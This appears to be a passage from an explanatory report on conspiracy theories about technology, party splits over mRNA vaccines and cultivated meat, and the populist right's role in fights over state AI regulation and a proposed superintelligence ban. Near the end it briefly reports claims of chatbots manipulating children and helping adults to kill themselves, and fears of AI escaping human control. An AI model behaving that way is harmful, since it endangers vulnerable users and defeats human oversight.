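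Callison and Slobodian think shared enemies unite the movements more than shared goals do. These enemies include technology companies, drug companies and big banks, which correspond closely to the AI, vaccines and digital money in the Great Reset theory. That may be part of the theory's appeal. A supporter of alternative medicine who distrusts vaccines and a libertarian who distrusts digital money can agree with each other without either giving anything up.

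They don't necessarily oppose all surveillance. Querdenken's leader, the software entrepreneur Michael Ballweg, had earlier developed an app that uses a phone's location to warn parents when a child doesn't arrive on time. He was presumably less concerned about tracking itself than about who does it.

### How many people believe in the Great Reset plot

The clearest figure comes from a UK survey of 2,274 adults in April 2023. King's College London's *Great replacement theory and conspiracies about 15-minute cities* reports that 29% thought it definitely or probably true that the Great Reset is a conspiracy to impose a totalitarian world government. Only about 10% chose "definitely true", according to the full results in King's College London's *Conspiracy belief among the UK public* (2023). As with the microchip polls, many of those who answered "probably" may never have thought about the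 claim before.

More people, 35%, agreed that governments will use central bank digital currencies (electronic money issued by a central bank) to control people's money and restrict their freedom. King's counts this as a conspiracy theory, but it is closer to a claim about a risk, since a government could restrict spending openly, by law.

In the United States, the polling company Rasmussen Reports and the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank, instead asked likely voters whether they favoured the Great Reset (*Voters Reject Great Reset Agenda*, 2022). Among those who knew of it, 76% of Democrats were in favour, while 76% of Republicans and 59% of unaffiliated voters were against. But Rasmussen's *Democrats, Younger Voters Welcome More International Involvement in U.S. Economy* found that only 35% of likely voters were familiar with the Great Reset and that 53% of these opposed it,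 so the opponents made up about 19% of all likely voters (0.35 × 0.53).

Those opponents include anyone who read Schwab's article and disliked the taxes, so the American figures can't show how many Republicans believe in a plot or whether the theory has more believers in the United States than in Britain.

### What technology leaders say in public

Critics of transhumanism can quote what technology leaders have published, without alleging a secret plot. For example, in his 2017 blog post *The Merge*, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, guessed that humans face two possible futures. In one, we are the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and then fade away. (A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system.) In the other, we merge with machines, which he thought was probably the best case. He wrote that the process had already begun and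 "probably cannot be stopped".

Like Altman, a policy writer in Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* expects a faster "fusion of man and machine" to help humans keep their grasp on the world. A critic can reasonably say that nobody asked the public about any of this. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Merge We're Not Ready For* objects that people nearly always describe the merge as inevitable and universal. If it were, someone who merely dislikes the idea could not refuse.

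Some critics read more into the post than Altman wrote. Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions* concludes that his utopia would mean the complete disappearance of humanity. But Altman presented fading away as the alternative to a successful merge, and he defined merging broadly enough to include becoming close friends with a chatbot. The Nation (2026) more carefully says that he doesn't expect humanity to last long in its current form. It also quotes his more recent statement that OpenAI wants to build tools for people, "not entities to replace them". He may have changed his mind, or he may have learned to avoid statements that alarm the public.

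AI researchers' jokes about "building God" are weaker evidence than blog posts. In *Searching for God in Silicon Valley*, Balwit (2026) writes that researchers often say this at parties, but that nobody she has met means it literally. As chief of staff to the head of Anthropic, she knows these people well but also has an interest in defending them.

The documented ambitions also differ too much to look like one plan. *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology* (Farrell, 2025) notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky, best known for warning that AI could kill everyone, hopes for perfect health and immortality. He shares this transhumanist dream with people whose companies he wants to stop. To show a conspiracy, a critic would need evidence that such people coordinate in secret or hide a harmful aim behind the published one. Altman's post is evidence of neither, since he put it online under his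 own name and asked the whole world to take the subject more seriously.

Istvan's reply to the conspiracy theorists is weaker than it could have been. He concedes that others can track some implants, and that only the rich could afford the best robotic heart, then priced at $200,000. He answers that prices fall, as they did for mobile phones, and that transhumanists don't want to be tracked either and will push for implants that prevent it. But cheaper implants could still be used to track people, and transhumanists would have to persuade the companies and governments that would make or regulate them. He also suggests that critics may object because they don't expect the technology to be available, affordable or desirable to them, but someone who wouldn't want a brain implant at any price would still want to know whether an employer could require one.

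## mRNA vaccines and cultivated meat as party issues

mRNA vaccines and cultivated meat (meat that companies grow from animal cells in tanks) each came to divide Democrats from Republicans within a few years. By contrast, Americans argued about genetically modified food for two decades without splitting by party.

### How an mRNA vaccine works

A cell keeps its DNA in its nucleus. To make a protein, it copies a stretch of DNA into messenger RNA (mRNA), which moves into the cytoplasm, the part of the cell around the nucleus, where the cell's machinery reads it and builds the protein. An mRNA vaccine delivers mRNA straight to the cytoplasm. After a COVID-19 shot, muscle cells use it to make the spike protein on the virus's surface, which the immune system learns to recognise. The cells then break the mRNA down, as KFF Health News' *MRNA Vaccines, Once a Trump Boast, Now Face Attacks* explains.

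An mRNA vaccine could rewrite someone's DNA only if something turned the mRNA back into DNA and inserted it into the person's DNA inside the nucleus. The vaccines contain nothing designed to do that. The Timmerman Report (2025), a biotech newsletter, asks in frustration why the industry can't get across that the mRNA never enters the nucleus.

It may be hard to explain that mRNA COVID-19 vaccines don't change DNA, because some other mRNA treatments are designed to. Some companies use mRNA to deliver gene editors, according to Portside's *How Political Attacks Could Crush the mRNA Vaccine Revolution*, a reprint of a May 2025 feature from the journal Nature. The mRNA in those treatments carries instructions for making a protein that alters genes, while the mRNA in a COVID-19 vaccine carries instructions for making only the spike protein.

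mRNA vaccines have caused rare cases of heart inflammation, from which most patients recovered fully. Someone who turns down a shot for that reason may be misjudging the odds, but the risk is real and worrying about it doesn't require believing in a conspiracy.

### Beliefs about the vaccines by party

The health research organisation KFF has asked about the DNA claim and vaccine safety. The table combines its polls from April 2025 (KFF (2025), 1,380 adults), January 2026 (KFF) and May 2026 (KFF (2026), 2,480 adults).

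| View, and when people gave it | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---:|---:|
| Confident that COVID-19 vaccines are safe, April 2025 | about 30% | 87% |
| Confident that they are safe for children, January 2026 | about 30% | about 80% |
| mRNA vaccines are "generally unsafe", April 2025 | 23% | 3% |
| mRNA vaccines definitely or probably change DNA, April 2025 | 37% | 13% |
| Mixed and mostly uncertain answers on four vaccine myths, May 2026 | 44% | 18% |

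The parties are much further apart on COVID-19 vaccines than on mRNA as a technology. In April 2025, 61% of Republicans and about half of Democrats said they didn't know enough about mRNA to judge its safety. The DNA claim can't account for all of Republicans' distrust of the vaccines. About 70% of Republicans lacked confidence in the COVID-19 vaccines and 37% leaned towards the DNA claim, so at least 33% distrusted the vaccines without leaning towards it.

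In April 2025 only 3% of adults called the DNA claim definitely true, while 26% called it probably true and 45% probably false. By May 2026 the share who called it definitely false had risen from 24% to 31%, and fewer people said they had heard it. Belief in a different false claim grew among Republicans. KFF Health News reports that four in ten Republicans in a poll published in January 2025 thought COVID-19 vaccines had probably or definitely killed more people than the virus, up from a quarter in 2023.

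Older vaccines divide the parties less. In the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health (2026) poll, 77% of the public, including majorities across party lines, wanted to require vaccination for schoolchildren. But confidence in vaccines is falling. A late 2025 survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 65% of adults thought the COVID-19 vaccine was safe, down from 73% in August 2022. The shares who thought the flu and measles vaccines were safe each fell by 5 points over the same period. Most of those vaccines don't use mRNA, so mRNA can't be the whole reason for the decline.

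### A party that turned against its own president's vaccine

Republicans turned against these vaccines even though Trump had supported them. His administration funded their rapid development through Operation Warp Speed, and he once called them a "modern-day miracle", according to The Washington Post's *RFK Jr. announces end to some mRNA contracts* (2025). In December 2021 an audience booed him for saying he'd had a booster.

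According to the feature in Portside, much of the hostility came from the speed of the approvals and from mandates. Governments, employers and schools required vaccination, and many who resented this came to see the vaccine as a symbol of government overreach. Trump had not given them a party cue to oppose the vaccines, but other politicians then did. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, called for a permanent ban on mandates for mRNA shots. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who had called a COVID-19 shot "the deadliest vaccine ever made", became Trump's health secretary in 2025.

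By April 2025, 73% of Republicans trusted Kennedy for reliable vaccine information, almost as many as trusted their own doctor (78%). Between 2023 and 2025, trust in the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) rose from 40% to 51% among Republicans and fell from 88% to 70% among Democrats. Confidence in the government to regulate AI also rose among Republicans and fell among Democrats after the change of president. KFF found no notable change in either party's confidence in the safety of COVID-19 vaccines between 2023 and 2025, so people seem to have changed their views of the CDC but not of the vaccines.

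### The Stargate announcement

On 21 January 2025, his first full day back in office, Trump announced Stargate, a new company that planned to invest $500 billion in data centres and other AI infrastructure. He appeared with Sam Altman of OpenAI, Masayoshi Son of the investment firm SoftBank, and Larry Ellison of the software company Oracle. *Remarks on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Development and an Exchange With Reporters* (Trump, 2025) is mainly about investment, jobs, electricity and competition with China.

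Cancer vaccines came up after Trump asked Altman how AI would help against disease. Altman gave a general answer about curing cancer and heart disease faster. Ellison then asked to step in, and said that fragments of a tumour float in the blood, so AI could find a dangerous cancer from a blood test. He said that once the tumour's genes had been sequenced, a vaccine could be designed for that one patient, and "that mRNA vaccine" could be made robotically, again with AI, "in about 48 hours". He did not say how long it would take to test such a vaccine.

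The 48-hour timeline was a promise about the future, but some evidence supports the medical idea. A cancer vaccine of this kind trains the immune system to attack a tumour the patient already has. KFF Health News reports that in some trials such vaccines roughly halved the risk of death and recurrence for certain patients.

Some of Trump's supporters were furious within hours. Western Standard's *MAGA nation pushes back on digital ID, mRNA vaccines* quotes one who warned that Trump would lose his base if he supported more mRNA vaccines, and another who said they would rather die of the Black Death than take an mRNA shot. The right-wing commentator Evan Kilgore wrote that the remark was a big turn-off and that much of the base despised Trump for Operation Warp Speed. According to AlterNet's *'Lives were lost'*, which summarises a Rolling Stone report, one user claimed that the pandemic vaccines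 were used to disarm people's immune systems. Public Health Communications Collaborative's *Claims about AI-driven mRNA vaccines stirs up controversy* found posts predicting a "mass extinction event", and others repeating the theory that the cancer vaccines were designed to treat cancers caused by COVID-19 vaccines.

Other conservatives welcomed the news. The Federalist's *Trump Announces $500B AI Infrastructure Plan That Could Help Cure Cancer* (2025) put Ellison's hope in its headline. The blogger Derrick Broze, himself alarmed by Stargate, wrote that some Trump supporters were shocked while others tried to explain it away. Nobody seems to have polled the public on the remark, and a handful of angry posts can't show how common the anger was. Three months later, most Republicans told KFF they had no view on whether mRNA vaccines were safe, so the outraged were probably a loud minority.

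Ellison's answer nevertheless linked two things that minority already feared. Someone who distrusted vaccines now had a reason to object to data centres, because a man building them had offered vaccines as one of their uses. Gold (2025), in *Say NO to the AI-Powered Biotech Takeover of Medicine*, described Stargate itself as "an AI-powered, personalized mRNA cancer vaccine" and warned of an unholy alliance between Big Tech and Big Pharma. She left out the data centres, which were the point of the announcement. The Western Standard also misreported the event, saying that the men had pitched digital IDs when Ellison had described electronic health records that would let doctors learn from one another's treatments.

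Gold's complaint can be read as a warning about two powerful industries, without any secret plot. Sansone (2025), in *Trump Administration Furthering Control Grid*, went further that June. He falsely claimed that mRNA causes cancer and said that the data centres would be used to control Americans. His account repeats the older story of a global elite's plan and adds the new administration to the plotters. A blog that reposted his article complained that Trump's most loyal supporters were ignoring the development.

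### The cancellation of August 2025

On 5 August 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) announced that it was winding down mRNA vaccine development at BARDA, the federal agency that pays for defences against pandemics and biological attacks. The decision affected 22 projects worth nearly $500 million. The department ended some contracts, removed the mRNA work from others and rejected proposals from companies including Pfizer and Sanofi. It let a few late-stage contracts finish and said other uses of mRNA in the department were unaffected.

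Kennedy said the data showed these vaccines "fail to protect effectively" against upper respiratory infections such as COVID-19 and flu. The money would go to "safer, broader" vaccines that keep working as viruses mutate, and the department gave whole-virus vaccines as an example. In the announcement, Kennedy made claims about safety and effectiveness that scientists could check against the evidence, and he did not allege a plot.

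Science News' *mRNA vaccines hold promise for many diseases* reports that scientists called the officials' concerns about safety and efficacy factually incorrect. Paul Offit, who directs a vaccine education centre at a Philadelphia children's hospital, told AJMC that the decision to defund mRNA vaccine research was "just wrong" and based on false claims about safety. Rick Bright, who ran BARDA during Trump's first term, said in WBHM's *Public health experts dismayed by RFK Jr.’s defunding of mRNA vaccine research* that the country was going "from 2025 back to 1940". Other experts in the WBHM article conceded that whole-virus technology has produced effective vaccines, but said it can have its own safety problems and is slower to adapt to a new threat.

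Kennedy was partly right about infection, since vaccinated people often catch COVID-19, especially as new variants appear. But his statement left out the strongest evidence for the vaccines, which is that they prevent severe illness. Mutation is also a poor reason to prefer whole-virus vaccines, since conventional flu vaccines have to be updated every year as the virus mutates.

Policies against mRNA vaccines may still harm cancer research even if they formally exempt it. One critic argues in Undark (2026) that vaccines for infections and treatments for cancer share the same factories, expertise and infrastructure. Elizabeth Jaffee, a cancer researcher at Johns Hopkins, has said that she may have to end her trials if funding runs out. Some companies have stopped calling their cancer treatments vaccines. Moderna, for example, replaced "cancer vaccines and therapeutics" on its website with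 "oncology". The new name might spare patients some needless fear, but people who already distrust the company could see it as an attempt to hide what the treatments are.

Seitz and Armour (2026) reported in March that the White House was pressing Kennedy to soften his approach to vaccines before the midterm elections, while his most committed supporters wanted him to restrict COVID-19 vaccines further.

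### Bills in the states

Republican legislators in at least seven states introduced bills to ban or limit mRNA vaccines in early 2025, some with criminal penalties for doctors who gave the shots. The Association of Immunization Managers (AIM, 2025) counted 547 vaccine bills that year, of which 32 (about 6%) concerned mRNA. By May 2025, none of the proposed bans or restrictions on mRNA medicines for infectious diseases had become law.

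Some of the most extreme proposals came in 2026. AIM (2026) listed four new mRNA bills in January, including a Tennessee bill to ban the vaccines entirely and another to classify them as weapons of mass destruction. The second is called the "mRNA Bioweapons Prohibition Act", according to BillTrack50, and would make possession a serious felony. Calling a vaccine a weapon implies that someone intends harm, so the title is conspiracy framing even though it names no plotter.

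The sponsor of a milder Idaho bill, Senator Brandon Shippy, told a committee that he wanted a two-year pause on mRNA-based COVID-19 products for children and pregnant women, as a precaution while the state reviewed the evidence, according to minutes from the Idaho Legislature (2026). But Idaho Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1346* (2026) calls the products "human gene therapy", which suggests to an ordinary reader that they change genes. It also cites thousands of reports of harm in a CDC database, but anyone can file a report, and a report doesn't show that the vaccine caused the illness.

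Both sides of these disputes appeal to freedom. DeSantis's proposal to ban mandates would leave people free to take or refuse the vaccine, but a ban on the vaccine itself would not. The head of the Idaho Medical Association told the Idaho Statesman that Shippy's bill would infringe on patients' medical freedom and parents' right to choose. Axios' *States push fight against mRNA vaccines* (2025) mentions a Republican lawmaker who agreed with the premise of one bill but "defaulted to the side of personal freedom" when she voted.

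Legislators have had more success regulating vaccines in food. ASTHO's *States Reassessing Vaccine Policy and Public Health Powers* reports that Utah now classifies any food containing vaccine material as a drug, and that legislators introduced similar bills in Florida, Alabama and Tennessee. Florida and Alabama were also the first two states to ban cultivated meat.

### Cultivated meat

In June 2023 federal regulators cleared two companies, Upside Foods and Good Meat, to sell chicken grown from cells. Hardly anyone had eaten it by 1 May 2024, when DeSantis signed a law that made it a crime to make or sell cultivated meat in Florida. He said in his official announcement that Florida was fighting back against the "global elite's plan" to force the world to eat meat from a petri dish, or insects, to achieve "authoritarian goals". The announcement named the World Economic Forum, the organisation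 behind the phrase "Great Reset".

The Forum had published articles in favour of eating insects and less conventional meat, and DeSantis could have disagreed with those arguments. The Forum had no power to force anyone to eat anything. The companies were only asking for permission to sell their chicken to people who wanted it, and the law took away people's choice to buy it.

DeSantis also appealed to the more ordinary interests of local farmers and ranchers. He promised to keep investing in them and said, "we will save our beef". Florida has a large cattle industry, and ranchers stand to lose money if cultivated meat ever becomes cheap. Upside Foods sued in August 2024, arguing among other things that the state was unconstitutionally shielding its own farmers from out-of-state competition. In April 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of the company's claims but let that one proceed.

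Alabama passed its ban on cultivated meat days after Florida. In 2025 Mississippi, Montana and Nebraska also passed bans, and Indiana and Texas passed two-year bans. All seven states had Republican governors. Neither ranchers nor Democrats were unanimous. Some Nebraska ranchers opposed their state's ban because they were confident they could outcompete cultivated meat. John Fetterman, a Democratic senator from Pennsylvania, publicly sided with DeSantis and said he would never serve it to his children.

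Republicans have passed nearly all the laws restricting cultivated meat, which shows that politicians are divided over it. The laws are weaker evidence about voters, most of whom have never seen the product on sale. Many Democrats may find it as unappetising as Fetterman does but see no reason to ban it.

### Genetically modified food

Americans strongly disliked genetically modified (GM) food too. In a survey that Sydney Scott, Yoel Inbar and Paul Rozin reported in *Evidence for Absolute Moral Opposition to Genetically Modified Food in the United States* (2016), 64% of people opposed it. Of those opponents, 71% (about 45% of the whole sample) agreed that GM food should be prohibited whatever the risks and benefits. These absolute opponents were more easily disgusted than other people, both in general and by the thought of eating GM food. Disgust predicted support for legal restrictions even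 after the researchers adjusted for how people judged the risks and benefits.

A second study, *Extreme opponents of genetically modified foods know the least but think they know the most* (2019), by Philip Fernbach and colleagues, compared how well people thought they understood GM food with their scores on a test of science and genetics. The more strongly people opposed GM food, the lower they scored and the better they thought they understood it. The researchers found a similar pattern for gene therapy but not for climate change. They suggest that climate change may differ because it is so politically polarised, and people take their view of it from their political group.

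GM food did not divide the parties in this way. In a 2016 Pew Research Center survey, 39% of Republicans and 40% of Democrats thought GM foods were worse for health than other foods. Congress passed a national labelling law that year with votes from both parties, and President Obama signed it.

### What the divided cases have in common

Disgust and poor knowledge can't explain why people split by party over mRNA vaccines and cultivated meat, because both were at least as common with GM food, which did not become a party issue. A threatened industry isn't enough to explain the split either, since sellers of organic food had a commercial interest in fear of GM crops. Many American farmers grow GM maize and soya, so a Republican from a farm state who attacked the technology would have been attacking crops his own voters grew. Democratic leaders had little reason to oppose the crops, since administrations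 of both parties had approved them. With cultivated meat, farmers stood to lose from the technology, and a Republican governor could please ranchers by attacking a product that few of his voters had ever bought.

The cases also differ in whether people were forced to use the product. Many people had to choose between a COVID-19 vaccine and their job. Nobody had to eat cultivated meat, but DeSantis alleged a plan to force it on the world. Campaigners against GM food complained that they couldn't tell what they were eating, a complaint that labelling largely addresses.

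In both cases that divided the parties, prominent politicians in one party opposed the technology and said an already distrusted elite was imposing it on ordinary people. But the order of events differed. Republican voters were booing the vaccine while Trump still praised it, whereas DeSantis banned cultivated meat before most voters had any experience of it. Three cases are too few to show which condition matters most, but they suggest that a party cue is most effective when it matches what supporters already feel.

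It isn't yet clear whether brain implants and gene editing will become party issues. In a Pew survey of 10,260 adults in November 2021, 56% said widespread use of brain chips to process information faster would be bad for society, and 13% said it would be good. On editing a baby's genes to reduce the risk of serious disease, 30% said good, 30% said bad and 39% weren't sure. Highly religious people were more likely to object to both. The survey predates the first human implant by Elon Musk's company Neuralink, in January 2024. Many religious conservatives vote Republican, so some voters would already agree with a Republican politician who campaigned against gene editing. A campaign against brain chips would be more awkward, because Musk, whose company makes them, was one of the party's largest donors in 2024.

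## The populist right and AI safety advocates, 2025 and 2026

Republicans passed nearly all the laws against cultivated meat, but they have been divided over AI regulation. Since 2025 the White House and Republican leaders in Congress have sought federal pre-emption, which would stop states from making or enforcing their own AI laws. Many Republican governors, state legislators and populist broadcasters have defended the states' right to regulate AI. The dispute put populist conservatives on the same side as most Democrats, children's advocates and people who fear that AI could escape human control, though their reasons differed.

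### The ten-year moratorium

On 22 May 2025 the House of Representatives passed Trump's budget bill with a clause that would have voided state regulation of AI for ten years. A later Senate version would have let states keep regulating AI only if they gave up federal money for broadband and AI. The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank that opposed the clause, said in *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* that it threatened a Utah law against advertising by mental health chatbots, laws requiring AI companions to disclose that they aren't human, and bans on pornographic deepfakes in states run by either party. Supporters of the clause said that state rules would slow American companies in the race with China, and that Congress would eventually write national rules.

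Microsoft, Meta and other large technology companies made the moratorium their top priority, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, also backed it. Seventeen Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general opposed it, according to Inside Privacy. Steve Bannon and Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri also opposed it, and Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene threatened to vote against the whole budget bill if the moratorium stayed in, according to CNN's *US Senate votes to strike controversial AI regulation moratorium* (2025).

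According to Axios (2025), some Republican senators resisted the moratorium because they thought their own states had good AI laws, and because the clause put popular internet grants at risk. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee first agreed with Ted Cruz, the moratorium's sponsor, to cut it to five years and exempt certain laws. She then backed out, saying in a statement to MeriTalk that the new text could still let Big Tech "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause.

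Senators were less united than that vote suggests. Cruz voted to remove the clause because it had already lost, and days earlier a five-year version had seemed possible. According to Newser's *Big Bill's AI Regulatory Ban Was Shot Down 99-1*, he then blamed China, California's governor and "radical left-wing groups", among others, but not the Republicans who had opposed him.

### Attempts after the Senate vote

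Republican leaders next tried to put pre-emption into the annual defence bill, and failed again. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order instead. It created a task force in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and withheld some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the task force has to win in court.

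The White House also pressured Republicans in the states. It told Utah legislators that it categorically opposed an AI safety bill by their Republican colleague Doug Fiefia. The bill would require AI companies to publish safety protocols and report incidents. Fiefia complained of interference by "an unelected federal bureaucrat" in Politico's *Poll* (2026). He withdrew the bill but plans to bring it back, according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026).

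The FRONTIER Act, by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, became the main bill in Congress. Their June 2026 draft proposed pre-empting state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The bill they introduced in July covers only developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would not pre-empt general laws, protections for minors or rules for people who use AI, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) and its companion article on EPIC describe.

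*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats then won both chambers in the November elections. On 19 November, Trahan published an outline that makes the bill's standards a minimum instead of a maximum, so more protective state laws would survive. By the end of the month, no pre-emption measure had become law.

The companies have a fair complaint about conflicting laws. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, told Keith's panel that some states require websites to check users' ages while others restrict the data needed to do it. Blackburn did not oppose pre-emption itself. In 2025 she wanted states to be free to regulate until Congress passed federal protections for children and privacy, and she later proposed a federal AI bill whose title refers to eliminating "regulatory interstate chaos".

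### What Republican voters said

Most polls on pre-emption had a sponsor that wanted a particular answer. In June 2025 YouGov, polling for the Institute for Family Studies, asked 763 people who had voted in 2024 whether they supported legislation that would "block states from regulating A.I. for ten years". 55% opposed it and 18% supported it, and Trump voters opposed it by a margin of more than 20 points. The question was short and included no argument for either side, though it didn't mention that a national rule might follow.

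The Institute for Family Studies' *Poll* followed up in November with a question about adding such a block to a military spending bill. According to its summary, majorities across parties opposed the idea, but only 43% of Trump voters did, and 32% were unsure. Some respondents may also have objected to putting an unrelated clause in a military bill.

Other sponsors worded their questions less carefully. Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025) reports that Republicans opposed the moratorium 50% to 31% when asked a plain question. But it also reports that 78% of Republicans agreed that "we shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade", which is worded in a way that is hard to disagree with.

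The technology industry's poll leaned the other way. TechNet's *National Tracking Poll* (2025) asked registered voters to choose between one national policy and "50 individual states mandating their own development policies", with no "don't know" option. The national policy won by 71% to 29%. The pollster then presented statements about China, start-ups and fragmented laws and asked again, and support rose to 75%. Such a small gain after so much persuasion probably means that the original wording had already had most of the persuasive effect.

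In the same week, *National AI Toplines* (2025), from the progressive campaign group Demand Progress, also asked 2,257 likely voters about a single national standard, but the alternative was a federal minimum that states could add to. Only 34% of all voters chose the single standard. The poll asked Republicans about pre-emption in several ways, and the table compares their answers with other polls of Republicans or Trump voters.

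| Choice offered | Sided with the states | Sided with federal rules or pre-emption | Source |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Moratorium in the budget bill, May 2025 | 50% | 31% | Common Sense Media |
| Block on state laws in a military bill, November 2025 | 43% | 25% | Institute for Family Studies |
| Bill to stop state AI laws, no party named, November 2025 | 47% | 41% | Demand Progress |
| Federal minimum plus state laws, or a single standard, November 2025 | 38% | 46% | Demand Progress |
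| Democrats' argument against pre-emption, or Republicans' for it, November 2025 | 32% | 44% | Demand Progress |
| Who should set the rules, states or federal government, spring 2026 | 24% | 59% | Politico |

In the Demand Progress poll, Republicans favoured the states by 6 points when the question named no party, and pre-emption by 12 points when it presented pre-emption as their own party's policy. This 18-point swing looks like the effect of the party label, but the second question also mentioned national security and growth, so the swing can't all be attributed to the label.

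Republicans seem to dislike banning state AI laws without replacing them, and to accept national rules more readily. But people can prefer federal rules without wanting to ban state ones, and 73% of voters in the Common Sense Media poll wanted both federal and state rules. The Tech Oversight Project's December 2025 poll included an argument for state laws, that they meet local needs, and one against, that they create a patchwork of regulations. Of all respondents, 57% wanted states to be able to pass AI laws and 24% took the opposing side.

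In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) tested whether the issue could change how people vote. Their survey for the Institute for Family Studies covered almost 6,200 people, many of them in five Republican states and Michigan. Each respondent read about a candidate with a randomly chosen party and position, and said whether the position made them more or less likely to vote for that candidate. Nationally, Republicans were close to neutral on candidates who backed pre-emption. Republicans in the 17 states where Trump did best said they were less likely to vote for such candidates, while those in Democratic states said they were more likely to.

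The likely reason is that pre-emption strikes down Republican laws in one place and Democratic laws in the other. Toscano and Stone conclude that Republicans across the country prefer candidates who oppose pre-emption, but their national result doesn't support this. They also warn readers to be skeptical of what people say about switching their vote.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

Three months after the Senate vote, some of the same people backed a much more radical demand. On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that has warned about AI for over a decade, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. Superintelligence is AI that would far outperform people at practically every mental task. The statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control,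 and there is "strong public buy-in". It has more than 71,000 signatures, including 5,000 from another group's petition.

Reuters' *US right-wing media figures, tech pioneers call for superintelligent AI ban* (2025) led with Bannon and the broadcaster Glenn Beck, who signed the call alongside the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026) also lists Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore, and Yuval Noah Harari. People who believe in the Great Reset plot like to quote Harari's remark about "hackable animals", so Bannon's audience might have expected Harari to oppose the ban.

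People can sign the statement without believing in a conspiracy or holding any view of the companies' motives, which makes it easy to sign for different reasons. The statement leaves open who would decide whether scientists agree and how large a majority would count as public buy-in.

The institute published a poll with the statement. According to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, 30% of American adults thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, and another 34% would allow it only after proof that people could control it safely. Only 5% favoured unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, summarised this as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", which counts everyone who didn't choose unregulated development as an opponent of a race.

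### Why populist conservatives oppose the companies

Hawley's objection to AI starts with its effect on workers. Toscano and Stone showed voters a passage, without his name, in which he says AI is "against the working man, his liberty and his worth" and is operating to "install a rich and powerful elite". 44% of the voters agreed. If he means that AI will make a few people richer and more powerful, he is making a claim about risk. "Operating to install" suggests that someone intends this, which brings the passage close to conspiracy framing, but Hawley describes the harm and leaves listeners to imagine the plan.

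Faith leaders stated their fears more directly. Moore called superintelligent machines "not only unacceptably dangerous and immoral, but also completely unnecessary". Joe Allen, who covered transhumanism for War Room, objects that transhumanists place human invention above God's creation. A Christian can hold either view without suspecting a secret plan. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which conservatives, unions and progressive groups signed that March, does not depend on such a suspicion either. It refers to an "influential fringe" that "advocates altering or replacing humanity itself", but people such as Sam Altman have openly published their thoughts on merging with machines.

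Amy Kremer, a founder of the Tea Party movement and of Women for Trump, chairs Humans First, a group that campaigns for AI regulation. She told the Washington Examiner (*From effective altruists to MAGA*, 2026) that she became involved after hearing about chatbots that manipulated children or helped adults to kill themselves. But in her press release she blamed "the same Big Tech billionaires" who had banned Trump from their platforms and "silenced anyone who questioned the COVID narrative". Some platforms did suspend Trump and remove posts about COVID-19, and announced that they had done so, but OpenAI and Anthropic had no social networks. Kremer treated all these companies as one enemy, which linked AI to a grievance her audience already had.

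In Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*, the organizer says of Big Tech that "they bought off everybody in Washington DC". AI investors do openly fund political committees, but the companies would probably not have lost their top priority by 99 votes to 1 if they had bought every politician in Washington.

### Humans First and its critics

Kremer's group began as an attempt to organise left and right together. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that researches AI risk and lobbies for regulation, set it up with a loan. It launched in March 2026 with a conservative wing under Kremer and a progressive wing under Alexander McCoy. A month later it became a purely conservative organisation. Kremer said the two sides didn't share a language, and that her people wouldn't trust a group with ties to the left. Allen, who had wanted a movement outside both parties,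 quit.

The case for working with people like Kremer is that AI safety will otherwise become a Democratic cause and fail whenever Republicans are in power. Brendan Steinhauser, a former Tea Party organiser who now runs the Alliance for Secure AI, recommended her because she can gather large numbers of ordinary people. Kremer believes that "the president can be moved on issues".

Trump's position has changed little. In May, more than 60 Trump loyalists, including Bannon, signed a Humans First letter asking him to have the most powerful models examined and approved before release. In September he called warnings about AI a hoax. Even so, Republican voters' support for more regulation seems to have held steady. Populist advocates may have helped sustain that support, but so might worries about chatbots and jobs. Humans First didn't exist when the Senate rejected the moratorium on state AI laws.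 Governors and legislators who wanted to keep their own laws did much to defeat it, and they didn't need a joint organisation.

Critics of the alliance worry that it makes unfounded claims seem respectable. Kremer was a leading denier of Trump's defeat in 2020 and an early promoter of the theory that Obama was born abroad. She also helped to organise the rally on 6 January 2021 that preceded the attack on the Capitol, though she took no part in the attack. Her spokesman replied that asking questions about the origin of COVID-19 and the 2020 vote isn't "pushing conspiracy theories". His reply is reasonable for the virus, because scientists can investigate whether it leaked from a laboratory, but courts and recounts looked for decisive fraud in the election and didn't find it.

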